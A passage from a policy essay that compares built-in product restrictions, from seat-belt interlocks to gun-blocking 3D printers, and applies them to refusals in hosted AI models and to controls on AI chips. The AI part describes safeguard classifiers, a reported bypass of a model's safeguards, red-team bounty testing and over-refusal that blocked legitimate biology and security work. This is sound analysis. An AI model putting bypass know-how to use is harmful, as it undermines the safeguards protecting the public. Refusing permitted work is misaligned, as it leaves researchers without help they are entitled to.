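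Both proposals start from mass killings, which account for about 1% of US gun deaths even under the Gun Violence Archive's broad definition of four or more people shot. Neither discusses suicide. A gun that could not fire when pointed at the person holding it would address the 23,000 suicides a year that no smart gun can prevent, and it would not require any assessment of the holder's intentions towards a stranger. It would still have to work at point-blank range, where a hand or tape could cover the sensor. If the gun fired whenever its sensor was blocked, anyone could bypass the restriction with tape. If it locked instead, mud on the lens could leave an owner unable to fire when attacked.

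## Why have some restrictions built into other devices lasted and others not?

Guns have their own lobby and constitutional amendment, so the smart gun's history might be a poor guide to restrictions in other products. Six other cases help test this. Two of the restrictions have lasted for decades, and Congress or the company that built them dropped two others. The last two, microstamping and gun-blocking in 3D printers, are mandates still pending official findings or an industry standard. Microstamping doesn't stop anyone from firing a gun, but it belongs here because California made it a condition of selling new pistols.

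### Two locks on the ignition

Most new cars sold in America in the 1974 model year had a seat-belt interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in the front had buckled up, rather like the lock on a smart gun. Federal safety rules let car makers choose between the interlock and automatic protection, such as airbags, and nearly all chose the interlock.

The seat belt interlock did get more people to wear belts. Leon Robertson of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 1975 that about 59% of drivers in cars with the interlock wore them, against about 28% in the previous year's models, which had only a buzzer and a light. Many of the rest had found a way around the device, such as leaving the belt buckled and sitting on it. The interlock also made false rejections, because the sensor in the passenger seat could mistake a dog or a bag of groceries for a person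 without a belt.

Drivers hated the seat belt interlock, and Congress ended the requirement in October 1974, little more than a year after the first cars with it went on sale. The new law barred regulators from requiring an interlock or accepting one as a way to meet the safety standard, and it limited the warning buzzer to eight seconds. Congress relaxed the law in 2012, but regulators still may not require an interlock. States instead began fining people for not wearing belts, starting with New York in 1984, and about nine in ten Americans in front seats now wear them.

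An alcohol ignition interlock works in much the same way, but it has lasted. The driver blows into a tube, and the car starts only if the alcohol in the breath is below a set limit. The driver must give more breath samples during the journey, so a sober friend can't start the car and walk away. Courts and licensing agencies in every state can order an interlock for people convicted of drunk driving, who normally pay for it themselves.

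The evidence that the ignition interlock works is the best for any of the six cases. In a Maryland trial in the 1990s, Kenneth Beck and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 1,400 repeat drunk-driving offenders either to an interlock programme or to the usual treatment. Within a year, 2.4% of the interlock group had committed another alcohol-related traffic offence, compared with 6.7% of the others. A Cochrane review in 2004 found that the benefit largely disappeared once the device was removed from the car. In 2016, Elinore Kaufman and Douglas Wiebe compared states and found about 15% fewer deaths in alcohol-related crashes where the law required interlocks for every convicted drunk driver. This is weaker evidence than the trial, since those states may also have been stricter in other ways.

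Alcohol interlocks also annoy their users. Mouthwash can cause a false rejection, and blowing into a tube at the roadside is humiliating. But a convicted driver's alternative is often having no licence, so the device gives them more freedom than they would otherwise have, whereas the 1974 interlock slightly restricted everybody. Also, few legislators will take up the cause of convicted drunk drivers.

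In 2021 Congress went back to a rule for everybody, telling the road safety regulator to require all new cars to have technology that prevents impaired driving. The regulator missed its November 2024 deadline. If the rule ever takes effect, it will show whether drivers tolerate an alcohol check when most of them have done nothing wrong.

### Copiers that recognise money

In the late twentieth century, colour copiers became good enough to worry central banks. Many banknotes now carry a pattern of five small rings, which the computer scientist Markus Kuhn noticed in 2002 while experimenting with a copier that would not copy money. Software in the copier blocks the job if it detects the rings.

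Image editors use a different detector. In early 2004 Adobe confirmed that Photoshop contained a module that recognised banknotes and stopped users from opening images of them. A group of central banks had commissioned the module and supplied it to companies, which adopted it voluntarily. Some users complained when they discovered the restriction, but it remained in place after the complaints faded.

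Almost nobody needs a high-quality copy of a banknote. US law allows colour pictures of money if they are one-sided and clearly larger or smaller than the real thing, so a copier that blocks banknotes may wrongly refuse a designer working on an advertisement. But the designer can get an approved image elsewhere, and most people who use copiers never learn that the restriction exists.

Detecting banknotes is also easier than most detection tasks. Central banks issue a limited number of designs, notes of the same design are practically identical, and the banks can print a mark on them for the software to find.

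It is less clear whether these blocks reduce counterfeiting. The share of counterfeit US notes made with digital equipment rose from under 1% in the mid-1990s to about half by the mid-2000s, according to the Secret Service. Printers and scanners were spreading quickly then, and the share might have risen further without the blocks. No public study seems to separate the two effects. Counterfeiters could also avoid the blocks by using older software or a free image editor without the module. The restriction has lasted because it bothers so few people, whether or not it does much to reduce counterfeiting.

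### Drones that stayed out of no-fly zones

The Chinese company DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones, built in limits on where its drones could fly. Fortune (2015) reports that each drone compared its GPS position with a map of no-fly zones. This technique is called geofencing, and some people now propose it for AI chips. The app warned pilots near a restricted area, and the drone would not enter it. A start-up called Airmap was helping to add temporary restrictions, such as those over a stadium during a match. DJI also planned a mandatory update that, unlike a rule on new guns, would extend the system to drones people already owned.

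No law required this. DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January that year its US apps would replace the no-fly zones with "Enhanced Warning Zones" based on official aviation data. Pilots would still see a warning but could fly on. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* notes that the old zones had included airports, nuclear power plants and wildfires. DJI said that the operator bears final responsibility. It also pointed to Remote ID, a federal rule that makes most drones broadcast their identity and position so that authorities can find pilots who break the rules.

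The US government was considering a ban on DJI's products at the time, and some people suspected that the company no longer wanted to help secure American airspace. heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* raises this possibility but also gives a good reason to doubt it. DJI had made the same change in Britain, France, Germany and Belgium in January 2024 and extended it to the rest of the EU a year later.

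Geofencing stopped some flights, including lawful ones. A photographer or fire crew with permission to fly in a restricted zone first had to get DJI to unlock it, and the unlocking could fail at a bad moment. Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of how many dangerous flights geofencing prevented. The Federal Aviation Administration was receiving more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports while the geofence was in force, though many of these sightings were unconfirmed and some of the drones came from other makers.

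### Marking every cartridge

California's 2007 microstamping law covered semi-automatic pistols, which eject an empty cartridge case after each shot. It required new models to have tiny characters engraved on internal parts, so that each shot would stamp the gun's make, model and serial number on the case. Police who found a case at a crime scene could identify the gun without recovering it.

California already kept a roster of handguns that dealers could sell to the public. The law required microstamping on any new pistol added to the roster, but exempted models already listed and guns for the police. The requirement was due to begin in 2010, but it had a trigger clause, like New Jersey's mandate. The state first had to certify that more than one manufacturer could use the technology without patent restrictions. A gun-rights group, the Calguns Foundation, therefore paid to keep the inventor's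 patent in force, although he wanted it to lapse. The group's chairman said this was much cheaper than going to court. The state certified the technology in May 2013, and the requirement took effect immediately.

No manufacturer added a microstamping pistol to the roster. CalMatters' *New law sets gun control to autopilot in California* (2020), an opinion article hostile to the law, reports 953 pistols on the roster on the day of the certification, 867 the following January and 496 in October 2020, a fall of 48% in seven years. Makers could not add improved versions of their existing pistols, so the roster shrank as they retired old models. Buyers could still get a pistol, but from a smaller selection of mostly old designs.

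Another rule would have made the first microstamping pistol unpopular with rival companies. For each new pistol the state added to the roster, it had to remove three older ones that lacked safety features, according to the California Senate Public Safety Committee's *SB 452 (Blakespear)*, an analysis of a later bill. As in New Jersey, a company that complied could reduce its rivals' sales.

A federal judge blocked the microstamping requirement in March 2023 in *Boland v. Bonta*. That September, California removed it from the roster law and substituted a slower process. The California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping* lists the stages. The department investigates whether the technology works, writes standards, licenses suppliers and checks whether the parts are commercially available. A ban on dealers' sales of new pistols without microstamping could begin only after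 those stages, in 2028 at the earliest.

The department has since found that microstamping works. The Smoking Gun's *California finds microstamping viable* reports that engraved firing pins regularly left legible marks, even after repeated firing. But the state tested only two pistols, with pins from a company that the technology's inventor founded. Meanwhile, the old roster is reopening to new models. *New Handguns Added to California Roster Pursuant to Boland v. Bonta* (2026), from the California Rifle & Pistol Association, reports that the state added 25 on 3 September 2026.

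Nineteen years after the law passed, its best-documented effect is on which pistols Californians could buy. It almost certainly has not helped police solve crimes, because dealers had no microstamping pistols to sell.

### Printers that check for gun parts

The newest of the six restrictions applies to 3D printers, which build objects from thin layers of plastic or another material. People can use them to make parts for guns without serial numbers, known as ghost guns. Lieb (2026), in *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns*, reports that police sent federal authorities about 1,600 privately made crime guns in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. The figures don't show how many were made with 3D printers.

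Legislators want software to compare every design with a library of gun parts and block those that match. Three states have got furthest:

- **New York** passed its law with the state budget in May 2026.
- **California** passed a much weaker one, which the governor signed on 26 September 2026.
- **Washington** considered a rule that would have applied from July 2027, but BillTrack50's *WA HB2321* (2026) records that the bill died in March 2026.

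Other states that tightened their laws on printed guns in 2026, such as Colorado and Virginia, mostly regulated people and design files rather than printers.

New York's ban on selling 3D printers without blocking technology has not taken effect. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) gives the state 90 days to convene a group of experts, who have a year to recommend standards. The state then has nine months to turn the recommendations into rules, and the ban takes effect a year later. If every step takes its full time, the process will last about three years and the ban will start in 2029. But if the group finds that blocking isn't technically feasible, the state doesn't have to write any rules until the group changes its mind.

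The law covers computer-controlled machines that cut material away as well as printers that add it. The New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), which contains the ban, exempts gunsmiths who hold both state and federal licences, once the attorney general has checked them. New York's restrictions therefore depend on who is using the machine as well as what they are making.

CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) shows that legislators weakened California's bill over successive versions. They first wanted the state to certify detection software, keep a list of approved printers and make it a crime to disable the block in order to make guns. They delayed the proposed start of the sales ban from March to December 2029. In July 2026 they dropped the proposed crime. In August they also removed the fixed date and the list, and made the whole duty depend on ASTM International, a private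 body that publishes technical standards.

According to the enrolled text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the state must check every three months, starting by July 2027, whether ASTM has published a standard showing that blocking is feasible. If it has, the state gets two years to write its own rules, and the ban begins a year after that. If the state finds a standard in July 2027, the ban could therefore begin in July 2030. If ASTM has published no such standard by July 2029, the state may stop checking.

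ASTM had no such standard in August 2026, according to *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* in the trade publication Fabbaloo, which later judged that ASTM was very unlikely to produce one. Manufacturers sit on ASTM's committees, so the companies that would have to comply can help decide whether the requirement ever takes effect. This weakness is milder than the one in New Jersey's trigger clause, which let a single company set off the ban by launching a product.

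### Can software recognise a gun part?

EFF's *Print Blocking Won't Work* (2026), from a digital rights group, explains that a 3D printer receives a long list of movements, such as "move from A to B while pushing out plastic", rather than a picture of the finished object. A program called a slicer produces this list by cutting the design into layers. One simple rectangular part needed more than 173,000 lines, and many printers have too little computing power to rebuild the shape from such a list. The maker would have to send every job to a remote computer for checking, which would let somebody else see everything a customer prints, or let the printer accept only files signed by an approved slicer, which would tie the customer to one company's software.

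Harmless objects can also look like gun parts. Rory Mir of EFF told Lieb that pipes can, and that an S-shaped wall hook can resemble the small part that turns a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. Film props and toys are harder to distinguish, because they are designed to look like guns. California exempts printers used only for making props in the entertainment industry, but a parent printing a toy pistol at home gets no exemption.

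Suppose, using invented numbers, that people in a state print 100 million objects a year, of which 10,000 are gun parts, and that the software catches 95% of the gun parts and wrongly blocks one innocent object in 1,000. It would block 9,500 gun parts and about 100,000 innocent objects, so more than nine in ten blocked objects would be innocent. To block no more innocent objects than gun parts, it could wrongly block only about one innocent object in 10,500.

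The software would also have to stop people who try repeatedly. If each altered design has a 5% chance of getting through, independently of the others, someone who tries 20 versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰). EFF points out that once a skilled user has published a version that passes, anyone who can print a gun today can print that one.

One supporter, Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which sells software for searching 3D shapes, told Lieb that the technique is mature and ready for this job, but the research offers weaker support. Li, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *C3PO*, trained software to recognise weapons from printing instructions and reported promising results. Their 62,200 images of finished objects all came from 22 designs, turned to different angles, so success with them would not show that the software could recognise a gun design it had not seen.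 *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models*, a 2026 paper on AI systems that turn pictures into printable designs, found single safeguards insufficient but got much better results from several layers of checks on the shape. A company that runs such a system can update those checks centrally, which is harder with a cheap printer that may never go online.

Several bills cite a product about which All3DP's *Lawmakers vs Logic* found no information except a 2024 press release. In *3D Printer Surveillance*, Schneier (2026) sympathises with the policy's goals but expects it to fail as copy protection on films and music did, because both try to stop a general-purpose computer from doing one particular thing. Even the head of the Association of 3D Printing, which supports both states' laws, told Lieb that "it's not going to work".

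The better argument for blueprint-blocking laws is that they don't have to stop everyone. Farrar, in *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, writes that supporters are betting that most would-be gun makers will give up if the easy way stops working. That is plausible for a curious teenager with a parent's 3D printer, but less so for someone who makes guns to sell and can buy one of the more than three million printers already in the world.

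The effect will also be hard to measure. *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026) cites state figures showing that the number of ghost guns recovered in crimes in California fell 17% in 2025 and 37% since 2021, before any printer had to block anything. A further fall after 2030 would therefore not prove that the software was responsible.

### Which features go with survival?

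The table compares the six cases on six points. For the 3D printers, it describes what would happen if the bans took effect.

| Restriction | Who bears the burden | Legitimate users blocked | Suppliers | Forbidden use | Unrestricted substitute | Duty on all sellers at once? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microstamping | Pistol makers and buyers | None when firing, but buyers lost new models | Many gun makers | None, since it marks every shot | Older models, used guns | Yes, but only for new models | Left the roster law in 2023, replacement pending |
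| Seat-belt interlock | Every new-car buyer | Often | A few large car makers | Narrow: driving without a belt | Older cars, a disconnected wire | Yes | Ended within about a year |
| Alcohol interlock | Convicted drivers | Sometimes | Several | Narrow: driving after drinking | Another person's car | No, the duty is on the driver | Lasted |
| Banknote detection | Almost nobody | Rarely | A few large copier and software makers | Very narrow: copying known notes | Older or free software | No duty | Lasted |
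| Drone geofencing | Pilots near restricted zones | Sometimes | One dominant maker | Narrow: flying in mapped zones | Other brands, home-built drones | No duty | Withdrawn |
| Gun-blocking 3D printers | Every printer buyer | Probably often | Many, plus open-source designs | Broad: many possible shapes | Older printers, out-of-state sellers | Yes, within each state | Not yet in force |

The two restrictions that lasted rarely inconvenience the general public. Banknote detection blocks something that hardly anyone wants to do, and the alcohol interlock is a nuisance only to people a court has convicted. The seat-belt interlock, which did not last, bothered millions of law-abiding drivers every day, and they could use their votes to press politicians to remove it.

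A narrow target also seems to help, mainly by reducing false rejections, but it is not enough by itself. The seat-belt interlock had a clear target, yet its sensor still registered shopping on the seat as a passenger.

Imposing a duty on every seller at once does not guarantee that a restriction will last. It prevents the problem New Jersey had, because no company can avoid the duty by waiting for another to move first, and the car makers did all comply in 1974. But it also means that all buyers face the restriction at the same time, which gives them a common grievance. A restriction can also last without a legal duty, as banknote detection did.

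The availability of substitutes can't explain the difference, because all six restrictions have them. How much people want a substitute probably matters more. Someone copying a family photograph has no reason to look for a copier without banknote detection, whereas a driver whose car would not start because a dog was on the seat had good reason to disconnect a wire.

Whether a restriction lasted is also a separate question from whether it worked. Congress abolished the seat-belt interlock even though it roughly doubled belt use, while banknote detection has lasted more than twenty years without good public evidence that it reduces counterfeiting. Only the alcohol interlock has both lasted and done well in a randomised trial.

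By these standards, the smart gun's history looks fairly typical. The restriction burdens ordinary buyers, a false rejection could get them killed, and unrestricted guns are easy to find. New Jersey's trigger clause made matters worse, but a law without one might have failed too, as the seat-belt interlock mandate did.

Six chosen cases cannot prove any of this. Even if each of the six features were either present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations, and these cases cover at most six of them. The selection also favours restrictions that caused a public argument. Many others may have failed before anyone noticed them, or may work so quietly that nobody writes about them.

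Drone geofencing fits the pattern worst. It had a narrow target, didn't affect most flights, and came from DJI, which controlled most of the market. Yet it was dropped, as the seat-belt interlock was, without a comparable public revolt, probably because nobody outside DJI was committed to keeping it. Central banks maintain the banknote software and courts enforce the alcohol interlock, but DJI paid for its geofence, dealt with the complaints and could switch it off in an update.

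## What does the record imply for refusals in hosted AI models?

The provider of a hosted AI model can change a restriction for every customer with one update, the same kind of control that let DJI switch off its geofence. Anthropic used that control in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable 5 on 9 June, and researchers at Amazon found a way past some of its safeguards. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It then trained a new safeguard classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and when access returned the next day, every customer got the model with the new classifier.

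No gun maker could do this. After Plore unlocked the iP1 with magnets, Armatix could not have fixed a pistol without getting it back from its owner.

### How a hosted model comes to refuse

Some refusals come from the model's training. Besides having people rate answers, developers write down principles, have a model criticise and revise draft answers according to them, and use the revised answers as training examples. The provider, or a business that builds a product on the model, can also add system instructions, which are text the model receives before the conversation starts. A bank might use them to keep its chatbot to questions about banking. Rewriting an instruction takes minutes, much less time than retraining a model.

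Safeguard classifiers work outside the model. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers as the model produced them. They started from a "constitution", a written description of what is allowed and forbidden, and used it to generate many artificial examples of both. To deal with a new threat, a provider can rewrite the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

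Checking everything this way added 23% to the cost of running the model in the first version. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper successor from Anthropic. A light classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% in one version, to a more accurate classifier that makes the decision. In the final design, the first check applies a simple formula to numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer, so it adds almost nothing to that cost. The classifiers also judge the answer together with the request, since an answer can look harmless on its own.

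A user can set off a classifier without typing anything suspicious. According to *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026), a post on a German security blog, Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results.

When a request on Fable 5 is blocked, an older or less capable model usually answers it instead. A false rejection therefore does much less harm than it does with a gun, because the user still has an assistant that was among the best available a few months earlier.

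### What the provider sees

A hosted provider can see every attempt to get around its model's refusals, look for patterns afterwards and close the account, whereas a gun maker doesn't learn that a thief has been trying to break its lock. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). The company described five cases.

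This oversight reduces users' privacy. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the page for its least restricted model, says the company keeps users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Gun owners who boycotted Colt after its former chief executive called for national registration would understand the privacy objection. They would also see the danger in the June shutdown, when an order about foreign nationals left Americans without a product too for nearly three weeks. A smart pistol that its maker could disable overnight would confirm many opponents' suspicions about the technology.

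### How hard are the safeguards to defeat?

The best-documented tests resemble the contest that the Justice Department planned for smart guns but never held. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its classifiers. Each tester looked for a single "universal" technique that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Other AI models graded the answers against a list of points, and an answer counted as harmful if it got at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. A technique that worked on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

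Cunningham and colleagues report 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the 2025 design, and two in 226,000 queries against a version that read requests and answers together. The second rate is less than half the first, but with so few cases, a gap that large would appear about a quarter of the time even if the two versions were equally strong. The final system is more impressive, because in over 1,700 hours of attacks nobody found a technique that got answers to all eight questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's.

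By the rule of thumb used for FN's pistol, 1,700 hours without a success give 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about one per 570 hours. Fifteen people working full time would put in 570 hours in about a week. The test therefore shows that the system would stop a lone amateur, and probably most small groups, but it can't show what a state laboratory would achieve.

Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute once needed minutes to find a universal technique for bypassing a model's safeguards and now need several hours, which UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) describes as a roughly 40-fold improvement. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that every system tested could still be bypassed and that protection varies between companies. Improving the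 best products therefore doesn't protect anyone from a user who chooses a model with weaker safeguards.

More recent evidence comes mainly from the companies. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, a safety report published with the model in September 2026, says the company had found no evidence of a "critical severity" bypass. Anthropic was judging its own product, as most smart gun makers did. However, government researchers had tested the safeguards on the original Fable 5 and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

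"Critical" also needs a definition. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic is drafting a scale that grades a bypass on four things:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily other people can find it.

New Jersey's commission never published anything this specific about what makes a gun "reasonably resistant". The first criterion is the most useful because it addresses whether a failure matters. A bypass does little harm if it reveals only what the user could have gotten from a weaker model.

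### Harmless requests that get blocked

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and in biology it went further, blocking almost every question at launch. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, said the safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

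Users' experiences varied widely around that average. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th. The older model that takes over blocked requests would have answered many of those questions correctly, so the testers presumably counted blocked questions as failures. On a broader test, Agents' Last Exam, the same article reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on diverted tasks and 22.0% overall. Those figures imply that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

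An invented example shows why even a very accurate classifier annoys so many people. Suppose that:

- a provider receives 100 million harmless requests a day and 100 harmful ones;
- its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones;
- it wrongly blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones, the share of real traffic that Anthropic's 2026 system flagged in a trial;
- each wrongly blocked user loses ten minutes.

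The classifier stops 95 harmful requests and blocks 50,000 harmless ones, or about 526 for each harmful request it stops. Users lose about 8,300 hours a day, which is 88 hours for every harmful request stopped. At the 2025 version's rate of 0.38%, they would lose about 667 hours. Eighty-eight hours is little to lose if the request might have helped somebody build a weapon, but a lot if the answer is in a textbook.

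The burden of wrongful refusals is also uneven. A classifier that wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests would block 5% of harmless biology questions if one harmless request in a hundred is about biology and all the mistakes fall on those. Somebody who asks twenty such questions a day would be blocked about once a day.

Researchers complained immediately. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash against Anthropic for rerouting questions about biology, chemistry and security away from a model it had promoted for drug discovery. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a newsletter commentary, called the filters "quite sensitive" and frustrating but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them.

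Anthropic then loosened them. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it rewrote the constitution with advice from experts and retrained the classifier, and the number of diverted biology requests fell by about 85% in its tests. Most questions about symptoms or lab results now get through. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and in August Anthropic conceded that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research".

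No smart gun improved that quickly, but a provider can tighten a filter just as fast. The classifier Anthropic added in June flagged more innocent requests during routine coding. In October, Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its generally available models "block most cyber work".

By November, the safeguards lowered scores only slightly on some tests. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, and they scored 74.6% and 75.3% on a test of scientific research. Anthropic lists a score for Mythos 5.2 but none for Fable 5.2 on its cybersecurity and protein-design tests, so it isn't clear how much the safeguards reduce performance for the users they affect most.

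### Vetted users

The closest AI equivalent of a smart gun's authorised user is a customer who has proved who they are and gets fewer refusals in return. Anthropic was already exempting some customers from its classifiers in May 2025, after checking each one by hand. In April 2026 it gave a model called Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, to eleven partners and more than 40 other organisations, as Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) records. In October it opened a wider scheme to applicants. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

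| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks to test a system | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

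An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration details and describes its security work. For the Red Team tier, it must also run background checks and supply evidence such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data remain forbidden in every tier, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion. A parallel programme covers biologists.

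OpenAI has a similar scheme. In April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The programme now has two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks, and individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI's help page says that the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, its newest large model, still apply to Blue users.

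A thief who steals a vetted user's credential gets that user's privileges, just as a thief who steals the ring can fire a ring-operated gun. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore tightened their account security. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that from September individual members had to log in with a physical device, and Anthropic requires organisations to replace their software access keys at least every seven days.

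The known results are mostly about benefits. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). This is a real gain because defenders can fix flaws they know about, but nobody has published how many of these vulnerabilities the partners would have found with an ordinary model. Neither company has said how many applicants it wrongly approved or turned away. A classifier interrupted van de Meer's work one day in September, and he applied for access and got it that same day.

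Identity checks also share a limit with smart guns, since an approved user may still intend harm. The people in Anthropic's five biology cases were scientists, so at least some might have passed the affiliation check that Wybitul proposes. Providers continue to monitor vetted users, so they can deal with this problem better than gun makers can.

### Have customers rebelled?

Hosted AI models have not faced a boycott over refusals like the ones that hit Colt and Smith & Wesson. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, although it refuses some requests. That figure predates the strict filters of 2026, but the security professionals those filters affect most have been applying for exemptions rather than leaving in visible numbers. Anthropic says reviews for its Red Team tier are taking longer than planned because of high demand.

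There is little evidence of people leaving for less restricted models. xAI launched its chatbot Grok in 2023 with a promise to answer questions that most other systems rejected. Grok found users but remained much smaller than ChatGPT through 2025, and in January 2026 xAI added restrictions after people used Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women. Some users switch to downloadable models with the safeguards removed, but there seems to be no reliable count of them. It is also hard to distinguish users who switch because of refusals from those who want a lower price or more privacy.

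The lack of backlash against refusals is better explained by how little most customers give up. Smart gun buyers pay extra for a product that may fail them, whereas the restricted AI model is often the most capable one on sale, and most sessions never trigger its safeguards. Ordinary users lose about as little as they do with a copier that won't copy banknotes, but the safeguards can block a virologist's legitimate work, as DJI's geofence did for drone operators. Virologists are unlikely to get Congress to act because there are far fewer of them than there were drivers affected by the seat-belt interlock in 1974, but a provider that wants to sell to drug companies has a commercial reason to listen to them.

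Distrust could still grow if customers came to believe that a safeguard served the provider's interests. According to Interconnects, the damaging part of the Fable 5 launch was a set of safeguards on work related to building advanced language models. Those safeguards may reduce a real danger, but they also restrict people who might compete with Anthropic. Smith & Wesson had already lost many of its customers because they distrusted the company's motives.

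### What the law requires

The EU, California and New York have laws regulating the developers of the largest models, but none of these laws lists requests that a model must refuse.

**The EU's AI Act** puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must test these models, including by attacking them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers that fail to comply. A more detailed voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, calls for safeguards that hold up under deliberate attack. Its examples include training a model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and releasing a model first to vetted users, but providers may choose other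 safeguards.

**California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that develops such a model and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and must report serious safety incidents to the state. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, but the company chooses the safeguards in its plan.

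**New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators agreed on changes that brought it close to California's law.

All three avoid the fault in New Jersey's mandate. Their duties depend on the size of a developer's own model, and in the two states on its revenue too, so a company that launches a better safeguard does not trigger a ban on its rivals' models. They also let providers replace a method that stops working, which a law prescribing particular refusals would make harder. Their weakness is that they leave providers considerable freedom to decide how much protection is enough. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, writes that the company blocked the five biology users voluntarily and that no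 legal guardrails protect against such misuse. The claim about guardrails is too strong for Europe, where the duty to mitigate systemic risk is legally binding, but fair for the United States, where no federal law requires a provider to block such a request.

The government action that most visibly changed a model's refusals in 2026 was the June export order, which was not issued under any of these laws. It led Anthropic to build a new classifier in under three weeks. By Anthropic's account, several older and weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same software flaws that had alarmed the government. If that is right, the new classifier prevented little harm and blocked more of programmers' requests.

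## What does the record imply for controls built into AI chips?

A chip maker has much less control over its product after the sale than the provider of a hosted model does. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, ships them to data centres in many countries, and a buyer can resell them, move them across a border or disconnect them from the internet. The US government has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have been evading the rules. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that he believed smuggling was happening.

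Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand the year before, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces the export rules, had no information about where exported chips were, according to TechSpot. It also has very little money or staff for following shipments through many countries and companies, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. This is why there is interest in hardware-enabled mechanisms, functions in the chip or its software that would do some of this work.

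### From inspections to remote shutdown

The mildest proposals need no change to the chip. An inspector can visit the data centre and count the chips, or a trusted company can sign a statement that it still has every chip it bought. Location verification goes a step further by using a server to check roughly where each chip is.

Usage reporting would show what the chips are doing. In a design that the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit published in 2023, a chip occasionally records a short mathematical fingerprint of the model it is training. The owner later gives an inspector the training records, and the inspector reruns small parts of the training to check whether the fingerprints match. In a 2025 paper based on a workshop, Aidan O'Gara, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues discussed chips that could report how much computing was used or how the owner had connected them. They found many open questions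 about how to build such a system securely.

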